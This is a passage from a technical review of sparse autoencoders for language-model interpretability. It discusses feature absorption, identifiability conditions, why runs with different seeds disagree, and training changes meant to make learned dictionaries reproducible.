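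Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not eliminate it. Tang and colleagues prove that hierarchies produce absorption patterns at which training can stop.

Peng and colleagues show that a hierarchy doesn't always lead to absorption. If the child's coefficient is sometimes much larger than the parent's, any positive t would make z_p − t z_c negative on some inputs, which is impossible in an SAE with nonnegative latents. So t ≤ 0, and the parent's latent is active whenever the parent is present. We still can't recover the child's direction, but we can recover exactly when each feature is active.

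They used labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and biological species to look for parents and children in SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. The SAEs were trained on two text-embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text. At every level of the hierarchies, the best latents matched the labels most closely, on average, in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The latent for texts that begin with "a" became less accurate at medium sizes and then recovered. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest ones, so too small a k may have caused it.

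These results don't contradict Chanin and colleagues', since the best average score can still leave many features absorbed. Peng and colleagues used correlations between latents in the largest SAE on one of the models to extract 114,762 parent–child pairs, such as music and jazz, which shows how common hierarchies are. Unlike rules of spelling, some of these dependencies will have exceptions. With exact data, a few exceptions could be enough to determine the child's atom, but with a typical error of 41%, they would have little effect.

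Chen and colleagues' theorem for SAEs doesn't apply here either, because it requires any two features to appear together only rarely, and a child feature always appears with its parent.

### Is a feature a single direction?

All the theorems assume that a feature is one direction multiplied by a coefficient. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports exceptions. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic.

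If the activations covered every point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle equally often, they would not determine a unique set of atoms. With two signed coefficients, any two independent directions in the plane reproduce the circle exactly. If only one atom may be active at a time, with a nonnegative coefficient, seven evenly spaced atoms leave an average squared error of about 6%. Rotating all seven by the same angle doesn't change that error, so more data would not determine their orientation.

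If the circle contains only seven separate points, the ambiguity disappears, because an exact fit with one active atom per day requires an atom along each day's direction. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether a continuous circle or separate points fit better. They drew a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B and moved an activation around it at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

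Gupta and colleagues found evidence against the 2024 paper's conclusion that the circle represents time continuously. Stating a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with gaps between them. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved mainly towards or away from the centre, along what Gupta and colleagues call spokes.

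A spoke is a fixed direction with a varying coefficient, which is the form sparse dictionary learning assumes for a feature. The evidence therefore favours seven ordinary features over one circular feature for weekdays. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, so concepts such as numbers, colours or locations may still vary continuously.

The circular arrangement can still lower the spark. If the seven weekday directions lay exactly in a plane, any three of them would be linearly dependent, so the spark would be at most 3. This may be harmless, because Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem and Nelson and colleagues' theorem require independence only among the atoms in the union of two supports. A weekday token names only one day, so such a union contains at most two of the seven atoms, and these are independent.

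*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent a concept that varies continuously. The concept's values correspond to points on a curve or surface, called a manifold. The SAE can use a small group of atoms that together span the whole manifold, or it can cover the manifold with atoms that each respond to one region. Both ways allow more than one dictionary. In the first case, if the atoms in the group are always active together, we can replace them with other directions in the same span. In the second, we can shift the boundaries between regions.

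Nelson and colleagues' condition that the coefficients on each support fill a k-dimensional region may also fail if activations lie on manifolds. Forty coefficients can't fill a 40-dimensional region if the activations near some point have fewer than 40 degrees of freedom. Nelson and colleagues regard this case as pathological, but it would arise wherever an SAE uses 40 latents to represent a surface of, say, ten dimensions.

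There is also good evidence for single directions. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier identified first letters better than any SAE's latents did, so the information was available along one direction per letter even where an SAE had absorbed it.

Peng and colleagues matched atoms between SAEs of different sizes, using a threshold of 0.7. About 70% of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the atoms matched. For principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

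This is hard to explain if SAE directions are arbitrary. But about 30% of the atoms did not persist, and a persistent atom may still be a mixture, such as a child feature that has absorbed its parent. Also, the evidence comes from whole-text embeddings, which may have a simpler structure than single-token activations.

### Condition by condition

The verdicts in the table are for d = 768, K = 4,096 and k = 40, and order-of-magnitude comparisons ignore constants.

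| Condition | What needs it | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark above 2k | unique codes for every vector | 769 for a generic dictionary, but related features may share a plane | unknown |
| Coherence below 1/(2k − 1) | the coherence guarantee | impossible with more than 875 atoms | violated |
| k at most of order √d | Arora and colleagues; Chatterji and Bartlett | 40 against 28 | violated, if 40 features are active |
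| Independent atoms in the union of two observed supports | Garfinkle and Hillar; Nelson and colleagues | typical for random atoms, unproved for learned ones | unknown |
| Worst-case number of samples | Hillar and Sommer; Garfinkle and Hillar | 5 × 10⁸ tokens against 5 × 10¹⁰¹ | violated |
| Enough samples for random codes | Agarwal and colleagues | 512 million tokens against 140 million | met for common features |
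| Nearly exact k-sparse codes | all uniqueness theorems | typical error of 41% of the vector's length | violated by current SAEs |
| No opposite atoms | conditions on spark, coherence and RIP | opposite pairs among dense latents | violated, but merging the pairs repairs it |
| Equally common atoms | Agarwal and colleagues; Arora and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | general features are far more common than specific ones | violated |
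| Supports that isolate each atom | Garfinkle and Hillar; Nelson and colleagues | hierarchies, and absorption in every SAE tested | violated for child features |
| Coefficients that vary freely | Nelson and colleagues | depends on the activations' local dimension | unknown |
| One direction per feature | all theorems | weekdays fit, continuous concepts may not | unknown in general |

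## Which unmet conditions cause the disagreement?

Language-model activations violate several of the theorems' conditions, and any of these violations could make sparse autoencoders differ between seeds. To tell which ones do, we need explanations that predict different results, and the table lists five.

| Explanation | Unmet condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dictionary size | the learner knows K | agreement is highest at the true size, and runs with too many latents can disagree even if each recovers the truth |
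| Rare features | all atoms are about equally common | latents that are active more often agree more |
| Shared subspaces | the data isolate each atom from its neighbours | single atoms change with the seed, but the subspace they span does not |
| Optimization | training reaches the best dictionary | longer or better training brings runs together |
| No shared structure | the activations have sparse codes | seeds agree no more on a trained model than on a random one |

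More than one explanation can be right, since latents in the same SAE could disagree for different reasons.

### A dictionary of the wrong size

Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with too many or too few latents on synthetic data in which each sample had eight active atoms. They measured the mean matched similarity between each learned dictionary and the true one, and between dictionaries learned from different seeds.

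| Latents | True atoms | Similarity to the truth | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The number of true atoms also differs between the rows, so Song and colleagues warn against reading them as a head-to-head comparison.

The runs with 160 latents recovered the true atoms well but agreed much less with each other. Song and colleagues attribute this to selection ambiguity. When an SAE has spare latents, several can lie close to the same true atom, and each run ends up with a different set of near-copies.

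For example, suppose a true atom points at 0° in the plane and each run has two latents for it. They point at 5° and 40° in one run and at −5° and −40° in the other. Both runs contain a latent with a similarity of 0.996 to the true atom. If we pair these two good latents, the other two are 80° apart and the total similarity is 1.16. If we pair each good latent with the other run's poor one, both pairs are 45° apart and the total is 1.41. One-to-one matching that maximizes total similarity therefore uses the second pairing, which gives a mean similarity of only 0.71.

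The two scores also cover different latents, since the comparison with the truth uses only the 80 that match true atoms and the comparison between seeds uses all 160. If the 80 matched latents agreed across seeds at about 0.90, the other 80 would need to average only 0.64 to give the overall 0.77. The earlier argument that two runs far apart can't both be close to the truth doesn't apply, because it covers only dictionaries the same size as the true one. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem for an overestimated K also allows the extra atoms to differ.

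With 80 latents for 800 atoms, the disagreement does reflect poor recovery. In a nearly identical test in 20 dimensions, Song and colleagues' SAEs scored 0.74 against the true dictionary and 0.62 against each other. By a rough calculation, random dictionaries of these sizes would score about 0.67 and 0.50, so the SAEs did only slightly better than chance. The score against the true dictionary stayed at about 0.74 when Song and colleagues divided the 800 atoms into 100 groups of eight and built each sample from one whole group. The atoms in a group then always appear together, so the data can't determine them individually.

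Song and colleagues also varied k in a dictionary of the right size. Recovery was best when k equalled the true number of active atoms, and it fell faster when k was too small than when it was too large. But this test used eight active atoms in eight dimensions, where any eight independent atoms can reconstruct every vector exactly. Perfect reconstruction therefore couldn't identify the true dictionary, and the result may not hold for sparser data.

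Nobody knows the true K for real activations, so researchers can only vary the width. When Gerasimov and colleagues widened their SAEs, the share of unstable features rose in five of nine model-layer combinations and fell in four. The wrong-size explanation is consistent with this result, because some layers may need more latents than others, but it would also have been consistent with almost any other pattern.

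Some of the apparent effect of width may come from training time. Liu varied the width of SAEs on layer 21 of Pythia-410M from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of dimensions they use. With enough training, all the widths reached similar agreement scores, 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline. Earlier, agreement had seemed to depend on whether the ratio of width to effective rank crossed a threshold. The random baseline is about 0.1 in 1,024 dimensions, so the final scores correspond to similarities of roughly one half or less, and the SAEs still disagreed at every width tested.

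### Rare features

If rarity causes the disagreement, it should be concentrated in the latents that are seldom active. Song and colleagues found this pattern in their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M when they grouped the matched pairs from two seeds by how often the latents were active.

| Group | Mean similarity | Standard deviation | Pairs | Activations per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 0.514 | 0.28 | 127 | 0.1 to 2.4 |
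| Rare | 0.742 | 0.30 | 2,542 | 2.4 to 54 |
| Middle | 0.837 | 0.21 | 10,013 | 54 to 1,200 |
| Common | 0.888 | 0.16 | 3,548 | 1,200 to 27,000 |
| Commonest | 0.964 | 0.09 | 33 | 27,000 to 592,000 |

The SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, so a latent in the rarest group was active on only about 50 to 1,200 of them. That is plausibly too few to determine a direction in 768 dimensions. But the large standard deviations show that some rare latents reappear almost exactly under another seed, so frequency alone doesn't determine whether a latent reappears.

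Rarity also doesn't explain most of the disagreement. The rarest group is so small that it accounts for only about 2% of the total shortfall from perfect similarity, while the middle group accounts for 59%. Raising the similarity of the three rarest groups to 0.888, the value for the next group, would raise the overall mean from 0.83 to 0.89 and remove about a third of the shortfall.

Other studies of real activations found a weaker or less regular relationship between how often a latent is active and how similar it is across seeds. Paulo and Belrose report that the least active latents tended to have no counterpart in any other seed, but many unmatched latents were active more often than latents that had a counterpart in every seed. In Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 SAEs, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. Across a billion training tokens,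 0.18% is 1.8 million activations, so an unstable feature of average frequency does not lack examples, though many unstable features could be much rarer than the average.

These comparisons can't establish that rarity causes disagreement, because we observe how often a learned latent is active, not how often a true feature occurs. A latent may be rarely active because training left it in a poor direction.

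Synthetic data avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the frequencies. Song and colleagues divided 800 true atoms into ten clusters of 80 and made the cluster frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the ith most common cluster appeared with frequency proportional to 1/i. Word frequencies in natural language follow a similar law. Each sample used eight atoms from one cluster, and the SAE had 80 latents.

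The SAE gave common clusters more than their share of latents. A cluster's number of latents was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.34. By this formula, the most common cluster, with 34% of the samples, gets about 36 latents, and the least common, with 3.4%, gets about two. The latents also matched the true atoms better in common clusters.

Song and colleagues conclude that one SAE can be too large for some groups of features and too small for others. This is plausible for language models, but in their experiment every cluster had as many atoms as the whole SAE had latents. No cluster could have had too many latents, so they tested only whether an SAE can be too small.

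They then simulated a much longer tail, with 400,000 atoms in 50,000 clusters and an SAE of 1,000 latents. Latents that were active more often again agreed more between seeds. An earlier version of the paper also varied the number of latents, and the relationship was weak with 80 or 160 and strong with 10,000. In the ten-cluster model, this relationship nearly disappeared when they made the frequencies much more unequal, which is odd if rarity is the main cause.

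The long-tail model also has atoms that always appear together. Each sample uses all eight atoms from one cluster, so the data determine only the subspace that the cluster spans, however common the cluster is. The experiment shows that runs agree more where there are more data, but it can't show how rarity affects atoms that the data could otherwise determine. A better test would make every atom identifiable and vary only the frequencies.

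### Atoms that share a subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that seeds often find the same region of activation space but divide it into atoms differently. They began by comparing how many dimensions the stable and unstable atoms occupy. For this they used the effective rank, which counts dimensions but gives less weight to those in which the atoms vary little. If s₁, s₂, … are the singular values of a matrix of atoms, and pᵢ is sᵢ divided by their sum, then

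effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Two equal nonzero singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one of them shrinks towards zero, the effective rank falls towards 1.

In GPT-2, where d is 768, the unstable atoms had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 (0.59–0.65 times d), depending on whether the cutoff was a reappearance rate of 1% or 5%. A sample of stable atoms of the same size had an effective rank of about 620 (0.80–0.81 times d).

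The unstable atoms of different seeds also occupied similar regions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one seed's unstable atoms captured nearly as much of another seed's unstable atoms as that other seed's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one seed worked about equally well in another. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.67 and 0.73, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every atom unstable.

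This is good evidence that instability isn't spread evenly over activation space, but weaker evidence that the shared subspace causes the instability. A fixed subspace of 450 dimensions contains, on average, 59% of the squared length of a random direction in 768 dimensions, so two seeds would overlap considerably even by chance. The subspace also has enough dimensions for unique codes, because a generic dictionary in 450 dimensions has a spark of 451, and unique codes at k = 64 require only a spark above 128.

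The dictionary would be ambiguous if the unstable atoms in this region formed many small groups, with the atoms in each group lying in a plane or another small subspace and always active together. We can't determine whether such groups exist from the effective rank of the whole set.

The automatic explanations of the unstable features hint at what the groups might be. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone. Typical unstable features responded to words that start with "Tor", "Tro" or "wr". Many such fragments exist and they overlap, so an SAE could sort them into latents in many ways.

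#### How much the loss depends on unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues' masking experiment, described earlier, helps explain why training doesn't settle these directions. Removing stable features did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the unstable group accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations, based on average frequencies. The difference in damage remained after they rescaled the reconstruction to its original length. The training loss therefore depends little on any one unstable feature.

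The unstable features still have some use. When Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from atoms that had reappeared often and trained it a little further, some of the atoms moved towards less reproducible directions. Training would not have moved them there unless those directions helped the reconstruction.

#### A synthetic plane

To check that a shared subspace can produce unstable atoms, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary in 32 dimensions with 80 generic atoms and 20 atoms in a single plane. Each sample was the sum of eight atoms, all with coefficient 1. TopK SAEs recovered the generic atoms almost perfectly in every seed, but latents for the atoms in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As a group, these latents still spanned more similar subspaces across seeds than random latents would.

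Differences in direction within the plane can't explain a rate that low. At the threshold of 0.7, two latents match if their directions are within about 46° of each other. If each seed had 20 latents pointing in random directions in the plane, more than 99% of them would match a latent in another seed. With five latents, 77% would. So either very few latents represented the plane, or many of them pointed partly out of it.

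The samples also contained more information about the atoms than the SAEs used. About a third of the samples include exactly one atom from the plane, and subtracting the other seven atoms would reveal it. Gerasimov and colleagues approximated this by taking samples with one active unstable latent, subtracting the contributions of the stable latents, and clustering the remainders. The cluster centres were much closer to the true atoms than the SAE's latents were, though recovery was still partial. The procedure requires knowing the number of atoms in the plane, so it is a diagnostic and not a training method.

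In this model, then, the atoms in the plane are unstable largely because the SAEs fail to use the available information. Gerasimov and colleagues regard the subspace results as evidence for one mechanism and don't claim that it produces every unstable feature in language models.

#### Absorption

Hierarchies can also keep the data from isolating an atom. Paulo and Belrose doubt that feature absorption is the main cause of seed dependence, because absorption gets worse with longer training while the overlap between seeds increases. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, though the test they used was designed for a different part of the model. Absorption wouldn't necessarily make seeds disagree, since every run could absorb the same parent into the same children.

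### Training that stops too early or in the wrong place

Reconstruction loss is a poor guide to whether an SAE has trained for long enough. Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but SAEs trained from different seeds kept growing more similar for more than 1,000 epochs. Stopping when the loss levelled off would have produced far less agreement between seeds than the method can reach.

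The loss can be flat while atoms are still moving, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 5% of the activation vector's squared length there. If its atom is 30° off, the best coefficient still captures three quarters of that contribution. The error raises the loss by 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.001% of the total squared length. This is too small to see on a training curve, even though the atom's cosine similarity to the correct one is only 0.87. The same calculation shows why rare features and features with little effect on the loss would be the last to settle.

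*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that decoder atoms became more similar across runs as training continued, while agreement in activations and in functional tests lagged behind. High similarity early in training can be misleading. When Liu restarted dead latents, similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below its level in runs without restarts.

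Short training does not seem to explain all of the disagreement, because agreement levelled off below 100% as training continued. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable features was still growing at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly. Two of their other experiments on the same layer, with the same number of latents, gave unstable shares of 8.0% and 9.8% after what appears to be a tenth of the longest budget. In Liu's small transformer, agreement also levelled off before it was complete, at a similarity of 0.73.

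*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares runs with different seeds, and also two runs that start from the same weights but see the data in a different order. An atom counts as matched only if its nearest neighbour has an absolute similarity above 0.9. Between seeds, the overlap rose to 19.8% after 200 million activations. The two runs with identical starting weights began with complete overlap, which fell to 30.0%.

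Runs can therefore disagree even when they start from the same weights. If training were leading to one best dictionary, we would expect these runs to converge eventually, but they were still moving apart when training ended. They might have converged with longer training, so the result doesn't rule out a single best dictionary.

Training can also plateau when the true atoms are known. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), a study with nested features, took 20 runs that had failed to recover the features after 200,000 updates and trained them for another 200,000. The median similarity to the closest match rose only from 0.727 to 0.729, and none of the runs recovered the features. Training on small batches instead of the full dataset led to the same plateau faster.

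More training doesn't help an algorithm that is stuck in a local optimum, so a plateau doesn't rule out optimization as a cause of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the nonconvex loss, which has many local optima, though they say they would have expected different optima to share more features than they found. Classical alternating minimization also gets stuck, but in the synthetic experiments described earlier it missed only a few atoms.

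The encoder may also contribute to the disagreement. *Beyond SAEs* hypothesizes that dictionaries become inconsistent because training updates them with poor coefficients from a single encoder pass. Solving for each sample's coefficients throughout training made both atoms and coefficients more consistent across seeds on several vision and language models. This supports the hypothesis, although Nelson and colleagues found that an encoder with better reconstructions can make runs agree less.

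### Is there anything to find?

In Gerasimov and colleagues' control, most of the stability disappeared when GPT-2 had random weights, so whatever makes features reappear in the trained model must come largely from what GPT-2 learned. This result doesn't fit the strong form of the most pessimistic explanation, which is that activations have no sparse structure and each run imposes its own.

Automatic explanations did not reveal the difference, because many features of the random GPT-2 still had descriptions that predicted their activations well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and random Pythia models across a wide range of sizes and several ways of randomising the weights. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar explanation scores and reconstruction quality.

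A transformer with random weights still receives real text, and the same word produces similar activations each time. A latent can respond to that word and have an accurate description without representing anything the model has learned to compute. An accurate description is therefore not enough to show that an unstable feature is real.

The control doesn't rule out a weaker form of the pessimistic view. Most of a trained model's activations could have sparse structure while the remainder has none, and the unstable latents could be fitting that remainder. The reproducible subspaces are also consistent with this. Suppose part of the activations were Gaussian noise, concentrated in the same few hundred dimensions for every token. SAEs trained from different seeds would all find those dimensions, because the noise has a fixed distribution, but nothing in the noise would favor particular atoms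 within them.

### What the experiments can't separate

Short training is the cause with the most direct support on real activations, because agreement rose when researchers trained the same SAE on the same model for longer. It explains part of the disagreement in SAEs trained on few tokens, but not the 8% of features that remain unstable after 10 billion tokens on GPT-2. Width also has a measurable effect, but its direction varies by layer. We can attribute disagreement to too many latents rather than failed recovery only on synthetic data.

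The evidence on frequency and subspaces is less direct. Both are associated with instability in real SAEs, but nobody has changed either one in a language model while keeping everything else fixed. The synthetic experiments that control them have the weaknesses described above.

Some of the explanations are also hard to distinguish in principle. If feature frequencies follow a long-tailed distribution, no single dictionary size is right, because an SAE can have spare latents for common features and still have too few for rare ones. Larger SAEs may then overlap less between seeds either because their extra latents duplicate common features or because they represent rare features that smaller SAEs miss. To tell which, we would have to check whether the unmatched latents are near-copies of other latents in the same SAE.

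The effects of rarity and optimization are also hard to separate. A rare latent receives few updates, so a longer run gives it both more examples and more steps. Repeating tokens for more epochs would add steps without adding examples, and comparing this with training on fresh data would show which of the two matters.

It is hardest to tell whether a loss has several equally good dictionaries or one best dictionary that training can't find. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem on agreement requires a unique best set of directions and also requires every alternative set to be clearly worse. The calculation for a rare latent suggests that some alternatives could be almost as good. If they are, runs may keep disagreeing however long we can practically train, even though the best dictionary is unique.

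Comparing the final losses of runs with many different seeds on the same held-out tokens would help show whether poor optimization causes the disagreement. If the runs with the lowest losses also agree most with each other, poor optimization is probably responsible for much of the disagreement. If runs with equally low losses disagree as much as the rest, better optimization of the same objective is unlikely to reduce the disagreement.

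## Can training be changed so that runs agree, and would agreement show recovery?

If two runs use the same seed and the same arithmetic, they start from the same weights, see the data in the same order and return the same dictionary. But fixing the seed doesn't bring that dictionary any closer to the true one. Less drastic changes to training may also remove the differences between runs without removing the errors they share.

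### Two kinds of error

Suppose a true atom d exists. Let a be the matching atom from a run with a random seed, and let ā be the average of a over all seeds. Writing E for an average over seeds, we have

E‖a − d‖² = E‖a − ā‖² + ‖ā − d‖².

The first term on the right is error that changes with the seed, and the second is error that all runs share. For two independent runs, E‖a − a′‖² = 2E‖a − ā‖², so comparing runs measures only the seed-dependent error. If we fix the seed, the distance between runs drops to zero, but the distance from d stays the same.

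Some changes to training make the problem better posed by fixing a mismatch between SAEs and the theory, such as an encoder that can't compute the right codes. Others add a rule for choosing among dictionaries that fit the data about equally well. Such a rule can make runs agree even if the true dictionary doesn't satisfy it.

| Change | Condition it tries to restore | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signed coefficients | no opposite atoms | better posed |
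| Five-step encoder | nearly exact sparse codes | better posed, if the activations have such codes |
| Penalty on similar atoms | RIP for atoms that are active together | narrows the choice to dictionaries with stable codes |
| Weight regularization | a dictionary of the right size | better posed, if it finds the right size |
| Ordered latents | one best dictionary | narrows the choice |
| Anchoring | one best dictionary | narrows the choice, using outside information |
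| Archetypes | one best dictionary | narrows the choice to mixtures of data points |
| Pooling | training that reaches the best dictionary | selects atoms after training |

### Signed coefficients, a conditioning penalty and a better encoder

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE, adding them one at a time and keeping the rest of the training recipe fixed. The first was to allow negative coefficients, as Zhu and colleagues had done.

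The conditioning penalty pushes apart atoms that are likely to be active together. For each input, it takes the 2k latents with the largest encoder outputs and measures how far their atoms are from perpendicular, using the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1 described earlier. For atoms of length one, this equals the sum of each atom's squared cosine similarities with the others, averaged over the group. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, it is about 79/768, or 0.103.

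The five-step encoder starts from z = 0 and repeats the update

z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b))

five times, where AbsTopK keeps the k largest entries in absolute value and S is a learned matrix. A one-pass encoder computes each latent without regard to the others. Here S allows the active latents to correct for each other's interference.

After matching the atoms of two runs, Nelson and colleagues measured what share of the latents active in either run were active in both. They also used a slower solver, orthogonal matching pursuit, to compute codes with each learned dictionary. If the solver's codes agree across runs but the encoder's don't, the disagreement comes from the encoder.

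These are the results for noiseless data from 4,096 random atoms, with each row adding one change to the row above:

| SAE | Squared error | Atom similarity | Code overlap | Overlap with the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| + signed coefficients | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| + conditioning penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| + five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

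Most of the improvement in the atoms comes from allowing negative coefficients, but much of this gain comes from fixing a mismatch with the test data, in which half of the planted coefficients are negative.

With signed coefficients and one encoder pass, two runs share about 26 of the 40 latents active on an input. Using the solver raises this to about 38, so the dictionaries are good enough and the encoder is what limits agreement. The five-step encoder removes this limit. The penalty makes no difference because random atoms are already well conditioned.

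The similarities in the table compare runs with each other, not with the planted atoms. But these runs have almost certainly recovered the planted atoms, because an error of 0.001 with only 40 active atoms per sample would be very hard to achieve otherwise.

In a harder version where the planted atoms formed clusters, the three changes together raised atom similarity from 0.633 to 0.932 and code overlap from 0.149 to 0.873. The final SAE had a conditioning value of 0.230. Before the five-step encoder was added, the atoms were better conditioned, with a value of 0.095, but the error was eight times as large. Well-conditioned atoms are therefore not necessarily the right ones. If some true atoms are similar, a penalty on similarity can pull the learned atoms away from them.

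On Pythia-160M, the same changes had different effects:

| SAE | Squared error | Conditioning | Atom similarity | Code overlap | Overlap with the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| + signed coefficients | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| + conditioning penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| + five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

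Signed coefficients again increased agreement between runs. Two runs shared about 31 of 40 active latents instead of 23, while random choices would share fewer than one. The distance between matched codes, relative to their average length, fell from 0.492 to 0.212, but reconstruction error rose by 7%.

The penalty brought the conditioning close to that of random atoms. The solver's codes then agreed more, as we would expect from the theorem behind the penalty, but the SAE's own codes agreed less. On the vision model DINOv2, however, the penalty raised the overlap of the SAE's own codes from 0.524 to 0.585.

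On Pythia and DINOv2, the five-step encoder reconstructed the activations best, but its runs agreed least. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimization, since the encoder can compute better codes. They don't report the number of runs or error bars, so small differences, such as 0.873 versus 0.858, may be noise.

Better agreement didn't reliably come with more useful latents. Nelson and colleagues tested the Pythia SAEs on SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs. One test switches off latents to remove a misleading cue from a classifier. Signed coefficients lowered the score from 0.381 to 0.330, and all three changes together lowered it to 0.293. Nelson and colleagues suggest this test favours nonnegative SAEs, where a coefficient of zero clearly means a concept is absent. Accuracy at detecting known concepts stayed at about 0.91 for every version.

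### Putting the latents in order

Wang and colleagues train latents in a fixed order. Their loss averages the reconstruction error over every prefix of the dictionary, from the first latent alone to all K, so early latents must be useful without the later ones. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do the same with only a few prefix lengths.

According to a theorem by Wang and colleagues, if data have unique, nonnegative sparse codes, the minimiser of this loss is the true dictionary with its atoms sorted from most to least frequent. Sorting alone wouldn't raise matched similarity, which already ignores order. The theorem also needs stronger conditions than the paper states.

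Suppose the data are two unit vectors, x₁ and x₂, which are also the true atoms and have cosine similarity 0.6. Suppose also that k = 1 and the two prefixes have equal weight. With the first latent alone, the true dictionary leaves x₂ unreconstructed, an error of 1. With both latents the error is 0, so the average is 0.5. An atom halfway between x₁ and x₂ reconstructs each vector with an error of 0.2. If both vectors use it, the total error is 0.4 for either prefix. This is lower than 0.5, so every run that minimises this loss would agree on the wrong atom.

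Ordering worked well in the synthetic experiment described earlier, which had 100 atoms of unequal frequency. Wang and colleagues measured how similar the runs were to each other and to the true atoms, so we can estimate the two kinds of error. If s is the similarity between runs and t is the similarity to the true atoms, the seed-dependent error is 1 − s and the shared error is 1 − 2t + s.

| SAE | Between runs | To the truth | Seed-dependent error | Shared error |
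|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

The ordinary and ordered SAEs differ by only 0.09 in agreement but by much more in recovery. Most of the ordinary SAE's error is shared by all its runs. This division into shared error and error that varies between runs is approximate, because each comparison uses its own matching. For example, if two runs both learn three copies of a common atom, all three copies match between the runs, but only one can match the true atom.

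The ordered SAE also had a lower reconstruction error here, 0.007 against 0.026. This surprised Wang and colleagues, so they ran a second test with 32 atoms in 16 dimensions. In that test, ordered SAEs recovered the atoms about as well as TopK and Matryoshka SAEs but reconstructed the data less well.

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B from nine seeds. The ordered SAEs reconstructed slightly worse, so they compared checkpoints with similar losses. The early latents of the ordered SAEs agreed more across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs with random prefixes, but this advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. Over the whole dictionary, the ordered SAEs agreed less.

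A shared seed can inflate agreement between runs. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M, using the same starting weights but different text collections. Atom similarity reached 0.8, and the order of the latents matched almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their starting values. In that case, the high similarity mostly reflects the shared starting weights.

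### Penalising large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Because the decoder atoms have fixed length, the penalty acts only on the encoder. Latents that contribute too little to the reconstruction shrink to zero.

In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live latents that reappeared across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%, by Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion.

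But far fewer latents remained alive. At k = 40, their number fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose from fewer than 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative increase than in the percentage shared. The paper's interpretation is that the penalty mainly selects a smaller dictionary. Training an unregularised SAE with about 1,700 latents would test this, but the paper leaves that to future work.

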